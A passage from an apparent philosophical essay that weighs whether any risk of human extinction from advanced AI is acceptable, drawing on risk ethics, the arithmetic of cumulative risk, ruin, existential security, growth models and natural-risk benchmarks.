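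Another reply is to limit the risk to each person rather than the total risk. A court system is almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, but any one citizen faces only a small chance of being among them. This helps when different acts endanger different people. Huemer admits that it fails when two acts endanger the same person, though he considers such cases less common. It always fails for extinction, because both companies endanger the same eight billion people.

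A per-person limit on risk also ignores how many people are in danger, so it is a poor basis for special concern about extinction. Huemer imagines a soldier in a just war who can make the enemy surrender in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, which will certainly kill a million innocent people. If nobody may face more than a 10% risk, the soldier must launch the missile, because each resident of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%.

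A limit of zero avoids the two-act problem, since two acts that each carry no risk also carry none together. But it brings back paralysis. Huemer notes that if breaking a promise were always wrong, and any chance of breaking one counted, every action would be wrong because it might break a forgotten promise. A zero limit on extinction risk would likewise rule out having a child, since this raises by a tiny amount the chance that somebody will one day start a war that kills everyone. Campaigners can reply that such far-fetched chances do not count as real, but then they need a way to tell which chances do.

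### When people may endanger each other

Hansson tries to avoid paralysis by presuming that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and then asking what could override that right. He considers five conditions, each meant to correct a fault in the one before it.

| You may expose someone to a risk only if | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits to anyone outweigh it | A factory enriches a country and pollutes one village | The villagers bear the risk so that others can profit |
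| The benefits to that person outweigh it | A surgeon operates on a patient | Strangers could no longer drive past her house |
| The benefits to her outweigh it, or she gains from a system in which several people face the same risk | Everyone may drive | People cannot exchange one kind of risk for another |
| It belongs to a social system of risk-taking that benefits her | She lives near one factory and buys the products of another | A lower class could do all the dangerous work for a tiny gain |
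| The system also gives her a fair share of its advantages | Dangerous work earns fair rewards | It is unclear how to measure a fair share |

Hansson settles on the last condition, that the risk must be part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He calls it a preliminary proposal. He does not raise the last problem in the table, although he accepts that the condition needs more detail.

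Reciprocity explains why people may drive, but it does little to justify the risk that AI companies impose. Drivers endanger each other about equally, and almost anyone can become a driver. A farmer in Bolivia cannot expose an AI company's staff to anything like the risk they impose on him. The staff would die in the same catastrophe, but they chose the risk, are paid to take it, and can resign in protest, as Jacob Coxon did.

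A fair exchange is more promising, because a superintelligence could benefit nearly everyone. Suppose a girl can expect to live another 75 years, and there is a 1% chance that AI will soon kill everyone. The risk shortens her life by nine months on average. If AI medicine would otherwise add two years to her life, she gains from the arrangement. By this calculation, Hansson's condition could permit a risk far above zero, and far above what PauseAI or most of the Australians in Noetel's survey seem willing to accept.

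Hansson would probably object to such a simple calculation. He argues that averages are a good guide when a society makes many similar decisions, like setting rules for car safety, because good and bad luck then even out. A nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life is too large for any number of other decisions to offset, and so is extinction from AI. This is a good reason to demand a much wider margin between the benefits and the risk, although it does not establish how wide the margin should be.

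Consent could justify a risk without any calculation, but Hansson thinks that requiring everyone's actual consent would create "a society of stalemates". Neighbors could forbid each other to drive or to heat their houses with coal. For AI, the requirement would give each of eight billion people a veto. An alternative is to ask what reasonable people would agree to under fair conditions, but Hansson points out that philosophers have never found one attitude to risk that all reasonable people must share. Matthew Barnett and Joseph Miller, for example, would struggle to agree because their limits are so far apart.

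Institutions could consent on behalf of the people they represent. A parliament can license a nuclear power station without asking every citizen, and those who voted against it usually accept that it had the authority to decide. But a parliament represents only its own country. If the US Congress approved a dangerous AI system, people in Kenya would face the same chance of death without having elected anyone involved in the decision. An international treaty would do better, although many governments do not represent their own people well. The signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asked for strong public support before development resumes, which is at least a demand for this kind of consent. If that demand were met, they could drop their objection even though the risk was still above zero.

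Compensation is another common way to make risk acceptable. Endörfer argues that society often cannot sensibly ban highly beneficial activities that cause harm, and that a duty to compensate the victims is likely to be an important part of any compromise. Drivers, for instance, carry insurance. Compensation would be impossible after human extinction because no one would be left to pay or receive it.

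*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a related principle, under which it can be wrong to risk more harm than people could realistically repair. This would set extinction apart from most accidents, because no repair would be possible afterwards. A road death is also beyond repair for the victim, but other people can support the family and rebuild the junction where it happened. The principle would justify especially strict limits on risks to all of humanity, but it would still have to allow minute risks to avoid paralysis.

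### People who do not exist yet

Future people cannot vote, sign a treaty or receive an insurance payment. A government can appoint someone to speak for them, as courts appoint guardians for small children, but nobody can ask them how much risk they would accept. This seems to strengthen the case for zero, since people who cannot consent would bear the consequences.

Extinction complicates the argument from rights, though, because it would prevent most future people from ever existing rather than kill them. A girl born in 2035 and killed by AI in 2045 would have had her right to life violated. But if everyone dies in 2045, nobody is born in 2100, and it is doubtful that a person who never exists can have rights. The argument therefore covers people who will be alive when the danger arrives, but hardly applies to the loss of all later generations.

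The argument from value includes the loss of billions of possible future people, which is the main reason Bostrom and others regard extinction as so much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. But this argument depends on comparing possible futures, so a sufficiently good future can justify some risk unless avoiding extinction has lexical priority. A campaigner can't simply apply the strictness of the argument from rights to these possible people, because only the argument from value covers them.

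For people now alive, Hansson's condition is less absolute than a demand for zero risk, but still severe. A developer would have to show that each person exposed to the risk gains from it and receives a fair share of the benefits. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would shorten the expected life of a girl with 75 years ahead of her by about 40 minutes. If all the gains went to other people, she would still have a legitimate complaint.

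## Why repeated small risks add up

The arguments from value and from rights are about whether people may take a single risk of extinction. Another argument for zero tolerance is about taking such risks repeatedly. Anyone who runs a small risk of death often enough will almost certainly die of it, so perhaps humanity can survive only by refusing every risk of extinction, however small. The mathematics is sound, but it supports limiting the total risk much better than it supports banning every individual risk.

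### The arithmetic of survival

To get through two risks in a row, humanity must survive the first and then the second, so the chances of survival multiply, as they did for the two companies that each released a model with a 0.9% risk. For a series of n risks, the chance S of surviving them all is:

S = (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

The cumulative risk, the chance that extinction happens at some point in the series, is 1 − S. The formula assumes the risks are independent, so surviving one does not change the chance of surviving the next.

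| Series of risks | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|
| 1%, taken 100 times | About 63% |
| One in 10,000, taken 1,000 times | About 9.5% |
| 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, halving for ever | About 2% |
| 1%, then a half of 1%, a third of 1%, a quarter of 1%, and so on for ever | 100% in the end |

Adding the risks in the first row gives 100%, which is too high because a later risk matters only if humanity has survived the earlier ones. Adding is nearly right when the total is small, as in the second row, where it gives 10%. Joseph Miller's limit of one in 10,000 per model would permit the second row's total risk if developers released 1,000 models that each carried the maximum risk.

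In an endless series of independent risks, each below 100%, extinction is certain if and only if the risks add up to infinity. The chance of surviving a risk p is 1 − p, which is never more than e<sup>−p</sup>, so the chance of surviving them all, S, is never more than e raised to minus the sum of the risks. This limit shrinks to zero as the sum grows to infinity. If the sum is finite, the risks beyond some point add up to less than 50%. Their cumulative risk can't exceed their sum, so humanity has at least a 50% chance of surviving all of them. It also has some chance of surviving the limited number of earlier risks, so its overall chance of survival, the product of the two, is above zero.

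In the last two rows of the table, the risk per round shrinks toward zero. The halving risks add up to 2%, but the risks in the last row shrink so slowly that they add up to infinity, which makes the event certain to happen eventually. It would still take about 7 × 10<sup>29</sup> rounds for the cumulative risk in that row to reach 50%, so a danger can be certain in the end without being a practical concern.

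The results also change if the risks are not independent. Suppose developers release 100 AI systems of the same design, and there is a 1% chance that the design is deadly and the first system kills everyone. The cumulative risk is 1%, rather than the 63% it would be if the risks were independent, because surviving the first release shows that the design is safe. Uncertainty about the size of the risk has a similar effect. If there is a 50% chance that humanity faces a 1% risk every century forever, and a 50% chance that it faces none, it has a 50% chance of surviving indefinitely. Averaging the two into a risk of 0.5% per century would wrongly imply that extinction was certain.

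The same arithmetic applies to limits on AI companies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk that each leading company may incur, for example at 1% a month. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would run a risk of about 11%. If five companies did so and their risks were independent, their combined risk for the year would be about 45%.

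### Ruin

Some losses end a series of risks, and nobody can recover or learn from them. Mathematicians call such a loss ruin. For instance, a gambler who loses his whole fortune cannot bet again to win it back.

When a bet can ruin a player, the average result across many players is a bad guide for any one of them. Suppose a bet has a 99% chance of adding 10% to a player's wealth and a 1% chance of taking everything. If a million people each play once, their average wealth rises by about 9%. If they each play 1,000 times, the average rises to about 10<sup>37</sup> times what they started with, but only about 43 of them have any money left. The average is high only because those few are so rich. Humanity is a single player, and no other humanity's winnings could make up for its extinction.

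In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) use the idea of ruin to argue for extreme caution about genetically modified crops. They point out that people who take a tiny risk as a "one-off" and survive will find the next one just as reasonable. If people keep taking such risks, they will eventually be ruined with probability 1. Taleb and colleagues conclude that "we must consider *any* genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

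This conclusion goes too far. At one in 10,000 per exposure, the size of risk they mention, the cumulative risk takes about 6,900 exposures to reach 50%. People who took one such risk a year would have nearly 7,000 years before then to stop or reduce the risk. The player in the example who stops after ten rounds has a 90% chance of ending up with about 2.6 times his original wealth. Eventual ruin is a strong reason not to play for ever, but it doesn't determine whether he should play ten rounds.

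Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because its harm lasts forever, so no benefit could outweigh even a tiny chance of it. However, humanity's future is probably finite, since the stars will eventually burn out. If it is infinite, every nonzero chance of extinction is equally bad, because any such chance multiplied by infinity is infinite. The argument would then give no reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion risk to a 50% risk.

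Their own rule is close to a near-zero standard, which is less strict than these arguments suggest. They ask for scientific "near-certainty" that an action is safe, and they treat some risks as practically zero because life on Earth has survived trillions of small natural changes over three billion years. But even with near-certainty about each action, the risks add up. If officials approve 1,000 independent projects and are 99.99% certain that each is safe, the cumulative risk is 9.5%, as shown in the table.

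### The argument for drawing a line now

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, uses the mathematics of repeated risk to argue that people should refuse extinction risks from now on:

1. If people accept a risk of extinction for some benefit today, they will accept such risks again and again.
2. If they keep accepting them, extinction is almost certain.
3. Almost certain extinction is unacceptable.
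4. So at some point people must stop accepting any risk of extinction.
5. If they may put off that point, they can always put it off again, and they will never reach it.
6. Therefore they must stop now.

The post makes exceptions for AI that lowers the total risk and for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction. Even with those exceptions, several steps in its argument are doubtful.

The first step leaves out why people accept a risk. A patient might agree to a heart operation with a 2% chance of killing her because she needs it and, if it succeeds, may never need another. She has not agreed to have one every week. Similarly, people might accept a risk to develop a technology they only have to invent once, but refuse the same risk for a minor improvement.

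The post's own examples don't fit the pattern of endless repetition either. One is the first nuclear bomb test, which some people feared would set fire to the atmosphere, and another is the first particle accelerator, which might have made a black hole. Both fears were that the laws of physics allowed a particular disaster. Once the first test had left the atmosphere intact, a second test of a similar bomb carried almost none of that risk.

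The second step holds only if the risks are large enough or people take enough of them. A hundred risks of one in a billion add up to a risk of about one in ten million. The third step is hard to dispute if "almost certain extinction" means extinction within a few generations. But a risk of one in a billion per year adds up to a 63% chance of extinction over a billion years, which is much less worrying than a 63% chance this century.

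The fourth step is invalid, because people can keep taking risks forever and still keep their cumulative risk low, so long as each risk is sufficiently smaller than the one before. If the first risk is 1% and each later risk is half the previous one, they have about a 98% chance of surviving forever.

People can decide today how much risk they will take in total, but the fifth step assumes that the only limit they can set is a ban on further risk. NASA, for example, limits astronauts' career radiation exposure and still lets them fly. A similar argument would prove that nobody should ever drink a glass of wine, because someone who drank one every ten minutes would die, and a drinker can always put off stopping until after the next glass.

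Still, some drinkers find it easier to give up alcohol than to drink moderately, and the fifth step is more convincing as a warning about human weakness. Each new project will come with promised benefits, and the people who stand to gain from it will say it deserves an exception. Enforcing a total limit means adding up the risks already taken and saying no once the limit is reached, while enforcing a ban only means saying no. If people can't be trusted to keep to any limit except zero, zero might be the best rule even though a small total risk would be acceptable in principle.

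### Whether AI could end the series

Vladimir Nesov, a longtime LessWrong contributor, replied to the post that successful AI is "not just another draw out of the extinction urn". He meant that a superintelligence that did what people wanted might protect them so well that they would never face another serious extinction risk. Whether to build one would then depend on the alternatives.

The table uses made-up numbers to compare four policies. It assumes that humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction each century without AI, and that AI removes that risk once it succeeds.

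| Policy | Chance of surviving 1 century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never build AI | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| Build it now, with a 10% risk | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Build it now, with a 10% risk, but a risk of 0.1% per century remains | 90% | 89% | 81% | 0% |
| Wait a century, then build it with a 2% risk | 99% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Never building AI is safer than building it now for about the first thousand years, and more dangerous after that. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would therefore refuse the 10% risk, while someone who cares equally about the distant future might accept it if those were the only two choices. The third row shows how much Nesov's reply depends on AI ending the repeated risks completely, because if a small constant risk remains, AI only delays extinction.

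Suppose that delaying AI for a century exposes humanity to a 1% risk of extinction from other causes. The delay would still improve humanity's long-term chances if it cut the risk from AI from 10% to anything below about 9.1%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without fixed numbers. Superintelligence could reduce most other risks, so delay would leave people exposed for longer to dangers such as engineered diseases. Delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is more dangerous than all the other threats together, and to raise it if AI is less dangerous.

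Nesov thinks the risk of literal extinction from anything except AI is extremely small for the foreseeable future, and he guesses that biotechnology capable of killing everyone is at least many decades away. He would therefore work toward a global pause in AI development at least that long, provided researchers use the time to learn how to make AI safe. He also admits that a single company may face a worse choice, because its rivals will probably build AI if it stops.

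The benefit of a delay depends on how fast safety research progresses, which nobody has measured. Gan models a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along its original path. In one scenario, this cuts the chance of an irreversible loss of control from 75% to 8% during the period when AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they are more an illustration of how a delay could work than a prediction of its effect. A campaigner with zero tolerance would still reject the remaining 8%.

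Taleb and colleagues would probably distrust any plan to build one dangerous technology as protection against others. They warn that trying to prevent a disaster can create a new one, and they would rather remove the activity that causes the threat. But removing AI would still leave nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Nesov's reply refutes the claim that every risk leads to another, although at present it supports waiting more than hurrying.

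### Existential security

The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential security" to mean a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. In *The Precipice*, quoted in *What is existential security*, he calls zero risk "an impossible target" and says that trying to reach it may do harm. He proposes a "strict risk budget" for humanity's entire future, which each generation should use with great care.

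Ord calculates that if humanity held existential risk at 1% per century, it would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5% as long as it has existed so far. If it instead started at 1% and cut the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, it would have a 90.46% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Later generations would not necessarily have to work ever harder to keep lowering the risk, because an institution that one generation sets up to manage risks can also protect the next, and there may be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover.

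According to the same post, the total risk can stay small even if the annual risk stops falling, provided the annual risk is tiny and the future is finite. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

A budget of this kind can set a very strict limit on AI risk. In Ord's second series, the cumulative risk over all future centuries is just under 10%. An AI system with a 10% chance of causing extinction would use up that whole budget at once and leave none for later generations, so people can object to it without demanding zero risk.

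It is much less clear who could enforce the budget. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people can reduce the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but can do very little about the risk a million years from now. He calls this an intergenerational coordination problem. Whatever risks people today accept or refuse, their descendants can still build something dangerous or refuse to. This is another reason to doubt the first step of the line-drawing argument, which treats all generations as one person who repeatedly chooses to take risks.

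Thorstad also shows that for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years, the average risk per century would have to be around two in a million. Several well-known estimates put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. If later centuries were that dangerous, preventing extinction now would add much less time than people tend to assume. At a constant 20% per century, survivors would last about four more centuries on average, compared with 99 at a constant 1%. Refusing risks today therefore protects an enormous future only if the risk later becomes very small. Some writers believe that it will, and that we are living through an unusually dangerous period, a view Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis.

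### Whether stopping lowers the risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to think that the risk could fall. They describe the danger as a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in each period if it hasn't happened already. In their model, as before, long-term survival is possible only if the hazard adds up to a finite amount over all future time.

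In a simple model where the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, halting technology keeps the hazard at its present level forever. A world that stopped inventing things today would still have nuclear weapons, and a constant risk of nuclear war would eventually end it. If more advanced technology is safer, faster progress gets people through the dangerous period sooner. Aschenbrenner summarizes the idea in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* as "it is stagnation that is risky".

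Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why a richer world might choose to be safer. A family that can barely afford food will not spend much on smoke alarms, but a rich family gives up little by buying them and has a comfortable life to protect. The hazard could therefore rise while people invent dangerous technologies, then fall once they are rich enough to pay for protection.

Other assumptions lead to much gloomier results. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, which examines an earlier version of the model, points out that long-term survival depends heavily on how quickly danger grows with consumption and how well spending on safety reduces it. There is little evidence about either number. In the scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the hazard rises with consumption, but it rises slowly or stays below a ceiling. If consumption kept growing, the hazard would add up to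 infinity over time and extinction would be certain.

A different objection came from a reader who commented on *Existential risk and economic growth* and expected the hazard to drop nearly to zero if growth stopped for 1,000 years, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. This is plausible if most of the danger comes from creating a technology for the first time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that halting growth can lower the total risk in that case, because it avoids future experiments altogether. But if the danger comes mainly from technologies that already exist, a halt just prolongs it.

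AI probably involves both kinds of danger. Gan distinguishes the hazard of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the hazard of using an existing one. A pause removes the training hazard while it lasts, but not the hazard from use. Slowing down without stopping leaves the training hazard unchanged and adds months of hazard from use, unless researchers use the extra time to make the models safer.

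None of this shows that a ban on superintelligence would be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together, and they say that governments may often do better by encouraging some inventions and discouraging others. A country could ban superintelligence and still develop vaccines. Rapid progress in one dangerous technology can make survival impossible if safety measures don't speed up with it. Suppose safety measures divide the hazard by (1 + t)<sup>2</sup> after t years. If technology multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)<sup>0.5</sup>, the total hazard over all time is finite and people may survive. If faster progress raises that multiplier to (1 + t)<sup>1.5</sup>, the total is infinite and extinction is eventually certain.

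### From a budget to zero

A fixed limit above zero for each act cannot keep humanity safe forever. If people may always take another one-in-a-billion risk, and always do, extinction eventually becomes almost certain. This is a good objection to any per-model limit without a limit on total risk. But the limit on each act need not be zero, because people can divide a finite total risk among endlessly many acts, allowing half of it for the first, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third, and so on.

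Such a division looks unfair to later generations, who would have to live under far stricter rules than the people who wrote them. If every century instead has the same limit and humanity's future is endless, only a limit of zero leaves any chance of lasting survival. If humanity lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries, a total risk limit of 1% allows about one in a billion per century. That is above zero, but it would still rule out AI on nearly any published estimate of the risk.

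This argument therefore supports a limit of zero only with a further premise. The claim that people will break any limit except zero would be enough, but it needs evidence from cases where governments have tried to keep a risk under a strict limit. Another possible premise is that humanity already faces as much risk as it should accept. If the most it should ever accept is a 1% chance of extinction, and nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already put the chance above that, it should not accept any added risk from AI. This would justify zero added risk without claiming that tiny risks are always wrong, and it would still permit an AI that reduced the total risk.

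## The objection that every action carries some risk

Even if people resolved never to risk extinction again, they might have no option that carries no risk. This objection is strongest when it is aimed at the halt that campaigners want:

1. Every course open to humanity, including a halt to AI, has some chance above zero of leading to extinction.
2. A zero standard forbids any course with a chance above zero.
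3. Therefore a zero standard forbids every course, including the halt.

Humanity will either build advanced AI or not, so a standard that forbids both gives no advice. *Precautions & nature* makes a similar objection to strict versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a possible hazard before science has confirmed it. Regulation also creates risks, so a strict principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". This objection is closely related to the paralysis problem but does not depend on anyone's rights.

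The first premise is hard to deny if "zero" means exactly zero. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, puts the chance that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe above 10<sup>−30</sup>, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, describe critics who point out that either going to work tomorrow or taking the day off might somehow cause a world war.

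### How a halt could go wrong

A halt to AI has more serious dangers than these. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some, such as rules that produce paperwork but no safety, would mainly waste money or goodwill. Others could plausibly raise the chance of extinction. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that developers made a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ended. Governments could accuse each other of cheating and end up fighting. People would also be exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might have reduced, including those from existing AI.

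Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of this is, but a critic of exact zero doesn't need a large probability. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that a dispute over a pause leads to a war that kills everyone, a halt fails the standard. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support a particular policy. His main case for building superintelligence is that it could give people now alive longer and better lives, a benefit that a standard concerned only with extinction ignores.

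### Counting only added risk

A supporter of the halt can fully answer the logical objection by replying that the standard applies to added risk, not total risk. Of two options, the one with the lower total risk adds no risk compared with the other, so a rule against adding risk can't forbid both.

*On extinction risk over time and AI* adopted this rule after a commenter pointed out that people already face other paths to extinction, and that AI changes the odds. Its title originally asked whether it is reasonable to take a risk of extinction, but the author agreed that the better question was whether it is reasonable to increase that risk. The post therefore allows an exception for AI that convincingly lowers the overall risk, even if it brings risks of its own. The author thinks such an AI may be "a far cry" from reality, but worth investigating.

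This exception weakens the author's own argument from repeated risks, because even a constant yearly risk makes extinction almost certain eventually.

The exception also makes the dispute largely factual. Suppose that over the coming century the background risk is b, the chance that AI itself kills everyone is a, and AI multiplies all the other risks by k. For small risks, AI does not raise the total if, roughly:

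a ≤ (1 − k) × b

If the background risk is 1% and AI halves it, the AI can add up to about 0.5% risk of its own and still pass the test. If AI makes the other dangers worse (k above 1), even an AI that would never harm anyone by itself fails.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström quotes, would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. Under the rule that AI must not raise the total risk of extinction, a 2% risk from AI would be permissible only if AI cut the risk from other threats by at least two percentage points. Natural hazards pose far too little risk for this, so the case for accepting the 2% depends on AI reducing dangers that people create, mainly engineered pandemics and war.

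AI's effect on both is uncertain. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could counter new biological weapons and help governments avoid war. He also considers that slightly weaker systems might spread such weapons and make conflict more likely. In that case k could be above 1 for years before it fell, much as Joseph Miller of PauseAI expected.

Most wars and pandemics add very little to the risk of human extinction. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of places where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. An AI that prevented a war with 100 million deaths would do enormous good, but it might hardly reduce the risk of extinction.

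There is little evidence about the size of b. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) considers a scenario in which one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction. On that assumption and Kennedy's odds, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least one in 3,000, or about 0.03%.

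Waiting would usually be safer even with a background risk of 0.03% a year. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching AI with the risk that builds up during a delay. At that background rate, a year's delay would lower the total risk if safety research cut the risk from AI from 5% to 4.96%. A halt that drove research underground might not achieve even that reduction. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but calls any such estimate very speculative.

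### Requiring a credible mechanism

A proponent can also refuse to count possibilities that no evidence supports. Responding to the charge that the precautionary principle is absolutist, Sandin and colleagues say they found no authoritative version that requires action without particular evidence of a hazard. Sweden's chemicals law of 1985, for example, required a "reasonable scientific foundation". Under such a test, people may cross the street, because nobody has reason to think that crossing is more likely to start a world war than staying at home.

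A harder case arose when physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to smash gold nuclei together in a new collider. Some people feared that the collisions would create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, lists five things that would all have to be true:

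- Stable strange matter exists.
- Some negatively charged forms of it are stable.
- The collider could produce them.
- They would survive being slowed down by ordinary matter.
- They would then fuse with ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction.

Nobody had evidence for such a process, but it did not at first appear to contradict the known laws of physics. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing, but they might never have worked out those arguments if they had dismissed every danger that lacked evidence.

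The test can also miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a century ago, extinction from nuclear weapons might have seemed extremely implausible. The LessWrong author expects a similar problem with superintelligence, which might find ways to kill people that no human has imagined, just as chess programs find strategies no human has considered. A proponent can reply that a mechanism may be credible in outline even if nobody can fill in the details. For example, a beginner can be confident of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves will beat him.

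The objection still applies to a halt if only risks with a credible mechanism count. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics have credible mechanisms too, and a halt could prolong or worsen both risks. The requirement rules out far-fetched risks on both sides, but someone still has to compare the rest.

### Cut-offs for negligible risk

Regulators often ignore risks below a certain probability. They call such risks de minimis, a term from the legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles. Sandin and colleagues imagine a food dye with a one-in-10<sup>19</sup> chance of giving someone cancer over a 70-year life. Banning the dye would be absurd, and a cut-off lets regulators allow it. A cut-off also requires less knowledge than an exact estimate, because regulators only have to establish that the risk is below it.

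The US Food and Drug Administration used this idea in the 1980s as a reason not to apply a law that banned every cancer-causing food additive, in effect replacing a legal limit of zero risk with a small positive one.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a cut-off will either lead people to ignore risks they should not ignore, such as the certain death of a person, or be impossible for ordinary people to apply. Suppose a lottery kills one of its ten million ticket holders. Each holder's risk is below a cut-off of one in a million, yet somebody is certain to die. A regulator could avoid this by applying the cut-off to the chance that anyone dies, but would then have to know about every ticket. In reply, two defenders of the principle called it a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice", according to Stefánsson and Lundgren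 (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

Extinction avoids the lottery problem, because everyone would die in the same event and each person's risk would be as large as the total.

The threshold for ignoring a risk could be how abnormal it is. Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, defends a theory under which people may ignore sufficiently abnormal possibilities, whatever their probability. This could excuse someone who ignores a bizarre chain of events that starts with a walk to the shops. The theory is less helpful for superintelligence, because nobody has seen one and so nobody can say what would be normal for it.

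### Comparing AI with natural risks

A regulator could avoid an arbitrary cut-off by basing it on natural risks. Humanity has always lived with the risk of asteroids and volcanic eruptions, so perhaps people can treat any risk far below that level as zero.

Nobody can measure the background directly, because humans have never gone extinct. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead worked out which rates would fit with how long humanity has already survived. They assumed the same chance of natural extinction, μ, every year, from all natural causes, including unknown ones. The chance of surviving for t years is then:

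S = e<sup>−μt</sup>

Fossils show that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction over that period were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be below one in a million, so the risk was almost certainly lower. At a yearly risk of one in 87,000, the chance of surviving would be 10%, so the risk was probably below one in 87,000. The genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, is about two million years old. Applying the same 10% test to that longer period lowers the limit to one in 870,000.

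Only survivors can study their own past, so they would find that their species had survived even if the risk of extinction were very high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that humanity's 200,000-year record is still good evidence against such a high risk, because survivors in a very dangerous world would usually have a short history. In their example, humans typically go extinct after 1,000 years but need a million years on average to develop science. The few who develop science before going extinct would typically do so after only about 1,000 years.

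The argument fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, since any species that had developed science would then have a long history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. They also checked their limits against the fossil record of other mammals and the frequency of mass extinctions, and found no conflict.

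These figures are upper limits on the natural risk, not estimates of it. A better estimate exists for one natural hazard. Kent cites a yearly chance of about one in 100 million that an asteroid 10 kilometers wide hits the Earth, and puts the resulting risk of human extinction at between that figure and a tenth of it. Some people involved in collider policy discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below about one in a billion per year. The choice of natural benchmark makes an enormous difference to what would count as zero:

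| Natural benchmark | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from 200,000 years of survival, near certainty | One in 14,000 | About 0.7% |
| Limit from 200,000 years of survival, 10% test | One in 87,000 | About 0.1% |
| Limit from two million years of survival, 10% test | One in 870,000 | About 0.01% |
| Asteroid test | One in a billion | One in ten million |

The most permissive benchmark allows about 70,000 times as much risk as the strictest, because it relies on the shortest record and is set at the highest level of certainty about natural risk. If someone destroyed all the older fossils, the limit would rise, and a regulator who used it would permit a more dangerous AI even though nothing about AI had changed. A limit on natural risk is the most danger nature could pose without contradicting the fossil record, and it does not establish that people may add the same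 amount.

Kent makes a related objection to using natural risk as a benchmark. Everyone alive today will very probably die within 120 years, but this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year who had never agreed to the risk, even though those deaths would be few compared with natural deaths. Natural risk can also change. People may soon be able to deflect asteroids, which would lower the asteroid risk, and a regulator who used that risk as the benchmark would then have to demand safer AI.

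The asteroid test is also laxer than some existing safety policies. British guidelines on nuclear waste called for further safety work until the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed was below one in a million. Kent assumes that a typical accident would kill about five people, and calculates that the equivalent limit for killing everyone is about one in 10<sup>15</sup> per year. That limit is a million times stricter than the asteroid test.

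Past survival can tell us something about the risk of a human activity if the same thing has already happened many times in nature. Cosmic rays, for example, constantly cause collisions like those in particle accelerators. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses this to put the yearly risk of disaster from accelerators below one in a trillion, provided that equivalent collisions happen more often in nature. Superintelligence has no such natural precedent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their limits on extinction risk apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, which excludes AI.

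The researchers' median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment is also far above every benchmark in the table. A campaigner could therefore accept any of those benchmarks and still call for a halt today.

### Singling out risks that a few people impose on everyone

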